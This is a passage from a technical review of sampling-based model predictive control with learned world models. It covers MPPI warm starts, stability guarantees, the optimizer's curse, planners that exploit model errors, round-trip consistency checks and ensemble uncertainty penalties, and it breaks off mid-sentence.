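A linear cost has no minimum, so selection could in principle go on forever. Near a good plan, most costs are closer to a bowl. Ito, Honda and Wasa (2026), in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, work out this case for α = 1, with a linear model, a quadratic cost and infinitely many samples. Suppose the cost rises by *m* times the squared distance from the best plan, and the noise has variance σ². Each search then moves the shifted plan a fixed fraction κ of the way to the best plan:

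$$U_{\text{new}}=U+\kappa\,(U^*-U),\qquad \kappa=\frac{2\sigma^2 m}{\lambda+2\sigma^2 m}.$$

If the problem stayed the same and κ were 0.1, ten searches would close 65% of the gap and 80 would close 99.98%. The improvements from selection accumulate until the plan is optimal in the model, and the temperature affects only how quickly this happens.

Reusing the previous plan can cause problems because the machine moves between searches. Ito and colleagues call the shifted plan the controller's memory, and κ determines how strongly the controller corrects that memory when it observes a new state. When the noise is narrow, κ is small, and the controller nearly repeats its old plan regardless of what the machine is doing. If small deviations grow on their own, as they do for a pendulum balanced upright, the corrections can come too slowly to stop them.

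In the simplest case, the plan has one action, and shifting it leaves only a zero. Suppose a deviation grows by 8% per step without control, and the best action would cancel it. MPPI applies only the fraction κ of that action, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.08(1−κ). With κ = 0.1 the deviation shrinks, but with κ = 0.05 it grows by 2.6% per step, no matter how many candidates the planner draws.

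Ito and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists for every linear system whose deviations grow exponentially. If the noise is too narrow for the temperature, the controller fails even with infinitely many samples. They tested this on a simulated pendulum on a cart, whose deviations grow by 8% per step near the upright position. The theory predicted a threshold at a noise variance of 0.033. In the full nonlinear simulation, MPPI dropped the pendulum in all ten runs at variances up to 0.032 and in none at variances of 0.1 or more. The result was the same with 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates.

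Wider noise makes the controller react faster but wastes samples. In the same linear setting, the effective share of the batch is at most the product of √(1−κ²) over all directions of the plan. With ten directions and κ = 0.5 in each, at most 24% of the candidates effectively count. With κ = 0.9, the limit drops to one in 4,000. Changing the temperature does not avoid this trade-off, because κ and the limit both depend only on the ratio σ²/λ.

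How much this conflict matters depends on the machine. The margin was wide for the pendulum, where the share of effective samples fell below one half only at a variance of 2.0, some 60 times the threshold. The conflict was more serious for a simulated four-legged robot meant to walk at half a metre per second. At a variance of 0.1, only 1.2% of the samples were effective, yet the robot still stood in place or fell over under MPPI. It walked steadily only at variances of 1 or more. Williams and colleagues had noted in 2017 that useful paths are hard to sample for highly unstable systems, a related limit. They described cars as well suited to their method because cars are usually not unstable.

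Ito and colleagues solve this by calculating the first few actions with a conventional optimization step and sampling only the rest. Calculating one action was enough to remove the threshold on the pendulum, while the four-legged robot needed two. With 16 samples, the robot covered 4.8 metres in 12 seconds, compared with 2.6 metres using MPPI. The calculation requires extra simulations (257 per control step in this case) and a smooth cost function, so the method loses some of the advantages of sampling.

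### What stability proofs assume

A controller is stable if it brings the machine back towards its target after small deviations and keeps it there. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, prove a version of this for linear systems, and a companion paper, *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, extends the argument to nonlinear ones. Both proofs compare MPPI with an exact optimizer that has the same model and cost. If *Ū* is the shifted plan and *U*\*(*x*) the best plan from the current state *x*, the first action of MPPI differs from the exact optimizer's by at most

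$$\underbrace{K_\lambda\,\|\bar U-U^*(x)\|}_{\text{warm-start mismatch}}+\underbrace{r_\lambda(x)}_{\text{bias at the optimum}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_N}_{\text{sampling error}},$$

with high probability. The first two terms divide up the temperature bias described earlier. The first is the part that comes from starting in the wrong place, and the second remains even if the shifted plan is already the best one, though it is zero for linear systems with quadratic costs. As before, more candidates reduce only the sampling error, while a lower temperature reduces the bias.

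If the exact optimizer would stabilize the machine with some margin, and the error fits within that margin, MPPI stabilizes it too, apart from some remaining jitter. For nonlinear systems, the proof assumes that such an optimizer exists, that the best plan is unique, and that the stored plan stays within fixed bounds. The guarantee covers a limited period with a chosen probability, because Gaussian disturbances will eventually push any machine out of any bounded region.

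Yoon and Kim tested the linear theory on a system that closely resembles the cart, with a position, a velocity and one push per step. The controller was unstable with 10 and 20 candidates and barely stable with 50. Their theory, using a constant specific to this test, guaranteed stability with 153 or more candidates. Even with 10,000 candidates, the controller reduced deviations much more slowly than the exact optimizer, as expected at a fixed temperature.

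Yoon and Kim's guarantee applies once the temperature is low enough to keep the bias towards the old plan small. Ito and colleagues show what can happen at higher temperatures.

### Old plans in new situations

The mismatch is largest when the best plan changes suddenly. Suppose a robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left, but a person then blocks that side. The planner still draws its candidates around the old route. If a route on the right is five standard deviations away, about one candidate in 3.5 million gets that far. A controller that runs 40 searches a second with 1,200 candidates each would draw such a candidate about once every 73 seconds. Until then, the searches keep improving a plan in the wrong region.

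The same inertia is often useful. When both sides are equally good, a planner that starts without the previous plan may choose left at one step and right at the next, whereas a warm start makes it likely to keep its first choice. Wider noise makes switching easier, both when switching helps and when it is a mistake.

A disturbance to the machine can also ruin the stored plan. When the race car hit a hole or loose dirt, the plan for the next two seconds began from a state the car was no longer in, and every candidate near that plan could lead off the track. The next search was then centred on the best of these bad candidates. Williams and colleagues used two remedies.

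The first is to draw a few candidates, less than 1% of the batch, around zero instead of around the previous plan. In a batch of 1,200, that is at most about a dozen. These candidates are useless in normal driving, but if the previous plan has become worthless, one of them may easily beat all the others, and the search restarts from there. Because they come from a different distribution, the planner has to correct their weights to avoid introducing bias.

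The second remedy is the shrinking off-track penalty mentioned in the comparison with CEM. It is 10,000 × 0.9^*t* at time step *t* of the plan, or about 2 by the end of the horizon. A constant penalty worked in simulation with a perfect model but failed on the real car. After a strong disturbance, nearly every candidate left the track at some point and got a weight close to zero, which made the search unstable. With the decaying penalty, a candidate that stays on the track for most of the two seconds still gets more weight than one that leaves immediately. The penalty for a crash two seconds away can be small because the planner will search dozens more times before then.

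Apart from the remark about the constant penalty, Williams and colleagues did not report tests with either remedy removed. The car did recover from some large disturbances. In one run with a target speed of 8.5 metres per second, it slowed to 1.84 metres per second after a bump and kept driving.

### Learning how much of the plan to keep

How much of the old plan to keep depends on the situation, so a fixed rule is unlikely to be best. Sacks and Boots compare a warm-started planner to a recurrent neural network, which passes a memory from one step to the next. They keep the shift fixed and train a network to set, for each number in the plan, how far to move from the shifted value toward a newly proposed one. The training examples come from an MPPI controller that uses many more candidates.

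DMPO learns changes to the shift as well as to the update, and trains on task performance. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, compare it with several other planners on a task where an agent must find the door to another room. On the 100-step version with one of the two world models, DMPO succeeded in 69% of trials with 256 simulated plans per decision, while MPPI with 9,000 plans and a learned cost succeeded in 68%. A planner that learns only the update, in the same way as Sacks and Boots, reached 93% with 256 plans. With the other world model, DMPO reached 44%, below MPPI (53%) and the planner that learns only the update (47%).

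Sommer and Schilling's own planner starts each search from a plan of zeros instead of the previous plan. It improves that plan with a trained network, using nine simulated plans per decision, and succeeded in 99% and 94% of trials with the two models. The planners differ in too many ways for these figures to isolate the effect of the shift, but they show that a planner with a good enough update can succeed without a warm start.

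### Counting the bits of one control step

With a warm start, the selection behind one executed action can be measured in at least three ways. In the cart example with α = 1, the last search moves the push from 0.4 to 1.0, which diverges from that search's proposal by 0.26 bits. The divergences of all three searches that revised the push add up to 0.33 bits. The final push diverges from the original distribution around zero by 0.72 bits. As with the rounds of CEM, the 0.33-bit sum is too low because the shifts all go in the same direction. It would have been too high if later searches had reversed earlier ones.

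The first figure measures how much the latest search changed the plan, which can be very different from how strongly the planner has selected the action. Once a plan is optimal in the model and the machine behaves as predicted, each search leaves the plan unchanged, even though the plan may be extremely unlikely under the original distribution. After a disturbance, a single search can change the plan a lot while the plan gets worse.

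Measuring how far selection has moved the executed action requires comparing it with a distribution that earlier searches have not shaped. The obvious choice is noise around the default value given to new slots at the end of the plan, but the result then depends on that default. For example, steering straight ahead counts as unselected if new slots start at zero, but not if they start as a copy of the last action.

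Best-of-*n* sampling limits how much likelier the controller can make an action that exploits a flaw in the model. Warm starts also remove this limit, for the same reason that repeated rounds do in CEM.

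## When more search finds errors in the model

Repeated rounds and warm starts let a planner reach plans that a single batch would almost never contain. Whether this helps depends on why the model gives those plans a low cost. The predicted cost of plan *i* is its true cost plus an error,

$$\hat c_i=c_i+e_i,$$

and the planner picks the plan with the lowest sum. That sum can be low because the true cost is low, or because the error is far below zero. The more plans the planner compares, the more chances it has to find a large negative error, so the plan it picks tends to be one that the model overrates.

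### The optimizer's curse

The effect is easiest to calculate when all *N* plans have the same true cost and their errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner then picks the plan whose error lowers its predicted cost the most. As with the best of *N* Gaussian scores, this error averages about σ√(2 ln *N*) in size, or more exactly 2.88σ for 300 plans and about 3.8σ for 9,000. Although each plan's error averages zero, the predicted cost of the chosen plan is too low by that amount on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

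A plan whose true cost is higher than predicted can still be better than the alternatives. Suppose the true costs also follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of 300 plans then has a predicted cost 4.07σ below the average. Half of that gain is error and half, 2.04σ, is real. With 9,000 plans, the real gain rises to 2.7σ. Errors of this kind make search much less effective, but more search still lowers the true cost.

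In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for more general errors. If the errors average zero, do not depend on the true costs and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the chosen plan's true cost is on average at most 2σ√(2 ln *N*) higher than that of the best plan in the batch. An error that all plans share has no effect, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### How the true cost can rise

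More search makes the chosen plan worse when the model's errors are much larger for rare plans than for the rest. Suppose the model exactly predicts the costs of ordinary plans, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in a thousand exploits a flaw in the model. The model predicts that this plan will cost less than every ordinary plan, but its true cost is 10.

| Candidates | Chance that the planner picks a flawed plan | Average true cost |
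|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | −1.4 |
| 30 | 3% | −1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | −1.3 |
| 300 | 26% | +0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | +5.1 |

The predicted cost improves all the way down the table, while the true cost improves only up to about 30 candidates.

An adaptive search such as CEM also violates the assumptions behind the √(2 ln *N*) formula. The formula assumes that candidates are chosen independently of the model's errors, which is true only in CEM's first round. It also assumes that the errors are independent of each other, but a neural network usually makes similar errors for similar plans. If the model overrates the first round's elites, it probably overrates nearby plans too, and the next round draws mostly those plans. The search can then follow an error for 30 rounds as though it were a real improvement.

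Prediction errors also tend to grow as plans become less like the training data. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, Jia and colleagues compared the prediction error for each plan with the plan's distance from the nearest recorded demonstration. The rank correlation was 0.39 for one world model and 0.56 for another.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) gave an early description of the problem in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, calling planning with a learned model "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model", by analogy with images altered to make a classifier give a wrong label. They noted that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor and used it to plan 30 hours of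 settings for three valves. After 10,000 steps of gradient-based optimization, the plan moved the valves abruptly, and in the simulator the pressure exceeded its permitted limit.

The damage depended on the task and the optimizer. On a pole-balancing task with one action dimension, neither CEM nor Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, exploited the model's errors. On a running-robot task with six action dimensions, Adam exploited them heavily and CEM only somewhat.

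### Plans that a longer search loses

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often current planners do this. They ran each search once and, after every iteration, executed the current plan in the simulator from the original starting state. Their main example was DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the output of a fixed image encoder. In its Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in another room. CEM drew 300 candidates per iteration, kept 30 and returned the mean of the final Gaussian as its plan.

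Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations. It fell to 0.39 after 30, the standard setting, and to 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the median true cost began to rise after iteration 11. Success also fell with LeWM, the world model of Maes and colleagues, but by less. It dropped from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

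Comparisons among the candidates suggest why. When two candidates differed in predicted cost at iteration 10 on Wall, 85% of that difference also appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44% did, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that its final plan fails, out of those that its plan solved at some iteration. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The table also gives the final plan's success rate without and with a remedy called the round-trip check.

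| World model and task | Planner | Success, planner alone | Success with the check | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| LeWM, two-jointed arm | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
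| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

PushT is the task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The adversarial rate somewhat overstates the harm, because it counts a problem as lost even if only one of the 30 plans happened to solve it. This cannot explain the fall in success on Wall, which was measured by comparing all the plans at one iteration with all the plans at another.

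The results on Wall stem from an unusual error in the released training data. The images show the agent moving two units per unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and the planner exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned DINO-WM on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and its success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. The error had not shown up in the model's validation loss. Tian and colleagues report no comparable data error for Cube, so the 16% adversarial rate there may be more typical of learned models.

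*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) reports a similar reversal with a trained planner, though only in one of eight groups of tasks. With four updates, the planner chose a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 and completed the task. With eight or twelve, it chose one with a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed.

### The round-trip check

Adversarial plans are hard to filter out because they look much like good ones. On a scale where 1 means that a measure always separates the two and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. This makes sense because the planner has optimized both kinds of plan until their predicted endings look like the goal.

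Limiting actions to the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been outside that range. The planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

The *round-trip check* tests whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to look at two successive states and estimate the actions that led from one to the other. During planning, the network reads the predicted states of each candidate, and the planner compares its estimates with the actions in the candidate. If *r* is the average squared mismatch, the planner minimizes

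$$\hat c+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat c)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}\,r,$$

where sd is the standard deviation over the current candidates and β sets the strength of the penalty. An adversarial plan loses to a good one if its extra penalty is larger than its advantage in predicted cost. The check therefore doesn't have to identify adversarial plans reliably. It only has to penalize them more on average.

The network estimates the sum of five actions at a time because these world models predict one state per block of five. If each action is a movement, +2 followed by 0 ends in the same place as +1 followed by +1, so the network cannot infer the individual actions from the states before and after. On TwoRoom, a network could predict almost all the variation in the sums but none in the individual actions. Penalizing mismatches in individual actions, as an earlier method did, therefore penalizes good plans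 for unpredictable differences. That approach reached 0.64 on Wall, compared with 0.76 for the sums.

The check raised the success rate in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, significantly in five of them, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. On Wall, it also had a higher success rate than stopping CEM at its best iteration (0.56), tripling the candidates (0.45), or penalizing disagreement among five models (0.61).

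In five of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, success was lower with the check, so it makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before using the check. The check also doesn't stop exploitation completely. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can fail without exploiting the model if it never tries a good plan. Jia and colleagues separate the two cases using tasks with known solutions. After CEM fails, they compute the predicted cost of the known solution. If it is lower than that of every candidate CEM tried, they call the failure a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had sampled it. Otherwise, they call it a *scoring failure*, which Cai and colleagues call a ranking error.

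| Task | World model | Search failures among all failures |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 29 of 34 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 23 of 28 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 19 of 25 |
| Metaworld (robot-arm tasks) | DINO-WM | 0 of 67 |
| Metaworld (robot-arm tasks) | JEPA-WM | 0 of 85 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 0 of 15 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 0 of 10 |

On a separate set of 64 PushT tasks, the researchers executed 900 of CEM's candidate plans per task. CEM failed 20 of these tasks, and perfect scoring of the 900 candidates would have rescued only three of those 20.

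On Metaworld, the cost function itself works well. It separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when applied to the state that the robot actually reached, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's prediction of that state. The model typically overestimated the cost of the known solution by 0.58 and underestimated the cost of CEM's lowest-cost candidate by 0.29. This pattern matches the optimizer's curse, in which a search favors candidates whose costs the model underestimates.

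The results for Wall seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found many overrated plans there. The two studies used different planning horizons and elite fractions. Their findings are also compatible, because the plan chosen in a search failure may still have been overrated, even though some good plan had a lower predicted cost.

The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's weights at lower precision, which made its predictions worse, and kept the PushT task the same. Scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits.

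### Where a larger search helps

If the distinction is right, a larger search should help mainly where most failures are search failures. Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates. On PushT, tasks with larger drops in predicted cost also tended to have larger drops in true cost, with rank correlations of 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02, although the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model. The difference between the two environments was clear for DINO-WM but could be due to chance for JEPA-WM.

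Success rates changed less. With DINO-WM, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 on PushT and fell from 45 to 43 out of 112 on Metaworld. With JEPA-WM, they rose from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld.

A larger CEM run also samples in different places, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of candidates. To isolate it, Jia and colleagues took fixed sets of plans that they had already executed and used the model to choose from random subsets. On PushT, the chosen plan succeeded in 35% of tasks with one candidate, 65% with five and 69% with 900. Only 73% of the full sets contained a successful plan, so 69% is close to the maximum possible.

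In a test on Metaworld, the candidates were recorded demonstrations. When they were chosen by true cost, success rose from 45% with one candidate to 80% with 30. When they were chosen by DINO-WM's predictions, success rose to 54% with five candidates, then fell to 50% with 30. Adding candidates lowered success from 42% to 32% in the third of tasks where the model ranked them least accurately, and raised it from 47% to 63% in the third where it ranked them most accurately.

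A smaller search did not help on Metaworld either. When Jia and colleagues cut the candidates per round from 300 to 30, CEM with DINO-WM solved 9 of 28 development tasks instead of 13, and every failure was still a scoring failure. Overrated plans were so common that CEM could find one with only 450 evaluations.

### Failures that come from how the planner samples

Some search failures have a simpler remedy than more candidates. World models such as DINO-WM take actions in blocks of five. In the PushT training data, neighbouring actions are similar, and 79% of their variance lies in the block averages. CEM draws each action independently, so the draws largely cancel out within a block, and the block averages start with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the data. The block averages still receive only a fifth of the exploration after CEM refits the Gaussian.

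Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, drew one action per block and repeated it five times. Over 1,188 trials with three world models on PushT, Wall and PointMaze, this cut failures from 135 to 61. The models, cost functions and number of rollouts stayed the same, so the planner was responsible for at least 55% of the original failures (at least 38%, allowing for chance). This figure covers both missed solutions and exploited errors, since a different planner can avoid either. The improvement disappeared when the repeated actions started at the old standard deviation of 0.45.

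The same change did harm in a planner that executes the single best-scoring candidate, reducing success on PushT from 52 to 34 of 96 tasks. CEM normally executes the mean of its elites, which averages out extreme actions. Yin and colleagues examined 24 of these tasks and found that 35% of the five-step movements left the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under CEM. The median true cost was four times the predicted cost. Executing the best candidate helped iCEM when its model was an exact simulator, but with a learned model it can remove the protection that averaging provides.

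CEM and MPPI also get stuck when a robot must first move away from its goal, for instance to get around a block before pushing it. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) replaces them with a tree search, which keeps many predicted states and extends the search from each of them instead of narrowing in on one plan. With the same world model, the tree search solved 29 of 30 tasks on a real robot, while CEM and MPPI solved 23. On the ten tasks that required a detour, it solved nine, compared with five for CEM and MPPI.

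### Starting from demonstrations

A warm start from the previous plan can carry an error from one search into the next, while one from a demonstration begins near the training data, where the model is usually more accurate. Jia and colleagues looked through recordings for stretches of actions whose start and end positions matched those of the current task. In one method, they put 100 of these stretches among CEM's first 300 candidates. In another, they executed the average of the 30 closest stretches without using the model.

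| Task | World model | Trials | CEM alone | Warm start | Average, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 62 | 80 | 44 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 68 | 79 | 44 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 39 | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld, new tasks | DINO-WM | 168 | not reported | 100 | 127 |
| Metaworld, new tasks | JEPA-WM | 168 | not reported | 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 75 | 77 | 88 |
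| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 90 | 80 | 77 | 88 |

The warm start worked better where most failures were search failures, and the average worked better where most were scoring failures. On Wall, the recorded agents passed through the door at different times, so the average of their paths usually missed it. On Metaworld, at least one of the same 30 recordings would have worked in 159 of the 168 tasks. Using the model to choose among them solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, fewer than the 93 solved by executing the closest recording.

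A warm start can still help with scoring failures. On an earlier set of 112 Metaworld tasks, it raised DINO-WM's successes from 45 to 88, apparently because the search stayed near the demonstrations, where low predicted costs were more reliable.

Averaging's success depends on information the planner may not have. Jia and colleagues selected recordings partly by where the robot's hand should end up, and without that information the average solved 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks instead of 127. Most of its lead over the warm start came from placing the hand correctly, and its lead in placing the object could have been due to chance. RoboCasa is also an easy test, since a robot that stood still solved 69 of the 90 tasks.

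### Whether replanning corrects the errors

Replanning often limits the damage a bad plan can do. Yin and colleagues let the controller plan up to three times per trial. On Wall and PointMaze, standard CEM had failed 179 of 600 trials after the first plan but only 33 after the third. Replanning helped less on PushT, where a bad push can leave the block in a worse position. With one of the models, failures fell only from 23 to 19 of 150 trials.

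Tian and colleagues also repeated their main comparison with replanning:

| Task | CEM, one plan | CEM with replanning | Check, one plan | Check with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Cube, the check raised success with replanning from 0.70 to 0.81, and a single plan made with the check did better than ordinary CEM with replanning. Early stopping is another explanation, besides replanning, for the large gain on Wall. The standard procedure for that task ends each search after 10 iterations, just before CEM's plans begin to get worse.

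Replanning leaves the model's errors in place, as with the cart's spinning wheels, and it can increase exploitation of those errors if each search starts from the last plan. Boney and colleagues note that the planner then in effect spends more iterations on each action. On the running robot, planning with Adam failed completely even though the controller replanned after each action. Gao and colleagues rely on replanning to correct their model's errors, but they start every search from scratch so that errors don't accumulate from one plan to the next.

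## Penalizing uncertain predictions

Another defence against model exploitation is to lower the score of plans whose outcomes the model cannot predict well. Most planners find such plans with an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately on the same task. If the models make different predictions for a plan, at least some of them must be wrong.

### Noise in the world and ignorance in the model

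*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. Even a perfect model cannot predict when the next gust of wind will come. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would disappear with enough of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that represents both. It trains five neural networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, and the width of the Gaussian represents aleatoric uncertainty. Differences between the networks' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty, because the predictions can vary more where data are scarce.

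PETS simulates every plan 20 times. In one version, each simulation uses the same network throughout and draws every next state at random from that network's Gaussian. The variance of the results then has two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\text{average variance within a network}}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of the networks' averages}}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

For example, a standard deviation of 4 could combine 2.4 from noise with 3.2 from ignorance, since 2.4² + 3.2² = 4². *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) cautions that this method does not completely separate the two. One reason is that an average over a few simulations is itself noisy.

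A model's predictions of a plan's return can vary because the outcome is random or because the model has too little data. Penalizing the spread from randomness only makes the planner avoid risk, since the average prediction can still be exactly right. When the model has too little data, the average may be wrong, and a search tends to pick plans whose returns the model overestimates. The CEM planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) penalizes randomness but adds a bonus for uncertainty due to missing data, so that the robot collects data where the model has too little. It takes both kinds of uncertainty into account when predicting whether a plan will break a safety limit.

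### Four ways to score two plans

Suppose five models predict the return (the total reward) of two plans:

| Plan | Five predictions | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.6, 9.3, 10, 10.7, 11.4 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6.3, 9.2, 12, 14.8, 17.7 | 12 | 4 |

Common scoring rules disagree about which plan is better:

| Scoring rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
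| Mean | 10 | 12 | Y |
| Mean minus one spread | 9 | 8 | X |
| Worst model | 8.6 | 6.3 | X |
| Mean, excluding plans with a spread above 2 | 10 | excluded | X |

PETS scores each plan by the mean across its five models, with no penalty for uncertainty. Averaging reduces exploitation because an error in one model counts for only a fifth of the score. In the earlier case where all plans are equally good and the errors have standard deviation σ, the highest score among 300 plans is too high by 2.88σ on average with one model. With five models with independent errors, this falls to 1.29σ. If the models share half of their error variance, it falls only to 2.23σ, and adding more models cannot bring it below 2.04σ.

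If the penalty is β times the spread, plan X scores higher when β is above 2/3, and plan Y does when it is below. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* adds such a penalty to CEM, so the elites are plans that combine a high return with low uncertainty.

The worst-model rule implicitly sets a β that grows with the number of models. If the predictions are Gaussian, the lowest of two predictions is on average 0.56 spreads below the mean, the lowest of five is 1.16 below, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. With two models, the rule would still favour plan Y on average, by 9.8 to 9.4.

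Exclusion rejects any plan that crosses the limit, however good it looks otherwise. In *LS3* (2021), CEM gives a large negative reward to any plan that violates a learned safe set, a region of states that the planner treats as safe. To avoid getting stuck when no plan qualifies, the planner multiplies its threshold by 0.8 and restarts the search.

### The argument for pessimism

Let *R̂* be a plan's predicted return and *R* its true return. Suppose the prediction is never wrong by more than *u*, where *u* can differ from plan to plan, and the planner picks the plan *a* with the highest *R̂* − *u*. Then for any other plan *b*,

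$$R(a)\;\ge\;\hat R(a)-u(a)\;\ge\;\hat R(b)-u(b)\;\ge\;R(b)-2u(b).$$

The chosen plan is therefore at most 2*u*(*b*) worse than *b*. If the model predicts a good plan accurately, the planner does almost as well as that plan, however wrong the model is about others. A planner that maximizes *R̂* alone can do worse than *b* by as much as *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*), and *u*(*a*) can be very large because search favours plans with large errors.

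In the earlier example with one flawed plan in a thousand, such a penalty would prevent flawed plans from being selected. With 1,000 candidates, the average true cost of the selected plan would be about −3.2 instead of +5.1, and adding more candidates would again lower it.

In practice, *u* is unknown, so planners use a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement instead. The argument then works only if disagreement is large wherever the error is large, including for the plans that a search finds and not just for typical ones. The multiple also has to be large enough to cover the errors but small enough not to rule out good plans.

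### Whether disagreement reveals errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several measures of a model's uncertainty with its errors. They trained ensembles of models on recordings of simulated robots and tested them on recordings made under other policies. The standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, which includes the predicted noise, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the squared error for a running robot and 0.79 for a hopping one.

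They then tested the same measure on policies that exploited the models' errors. They trained policies inside the models without any penalty, selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed every predicted state and action in the true simulator. Disagreement was still informative, but while the correlation stayed at 0.79 for the hopping robot, it dropped to 0.61 for the running one. The correlation may be even lower for a planner that penalizes disagreement, because its search will favour plans about which all the models are wrong in the same way.

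Suppose every recorded push of the cart from the first section was below 1.5, so the wheels always gripped. All five networks may then learn that a push of size *a* adds *a* metres per second, and agree on the wrong prediction for a push of 2. Faulty training data can cause the same problem, as on the Wall task, where a disagreement penalty helped less than the round-trip check. The predicted noise cannot replace disagreement, because a network's variance can take arbitrary values far from its training data, as Chua and colleagues point out.

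Disagreement between the models in an ensemble is better at detecting large prediction errors than at detecting unfamiliar states and actions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting the largest tenth of prediction errors and 0.79 at detecting the tenth of states and actions furthest from the training data. Lu and colleagues found that the models can be both confident and accurate far from the data, so a planner that excludes everything unfamiliar would reject some plans that the models predict accurately.

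### How large the penalty should be

Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose settings for 12 datasets, and the best penalty weights ranged from 0.21 to 39. Tuning for an earlier method had covered only 1 and 5. The range is wide partly because the search also chose among different uncertainty measures. Measures based on the largest value in the ensemble grow as models are added, so their weights need retuning, while the standard deviation changes little.

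A simple calculation shows why no fixed multiple of the spread can be right in general. Suppose the true returns of plans are Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 3, and that each plan's prediction has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation equal to its spread. The best estimate of a plan's true return then lies between its prediction and 6, and it is closer to 6 when the spread is large:

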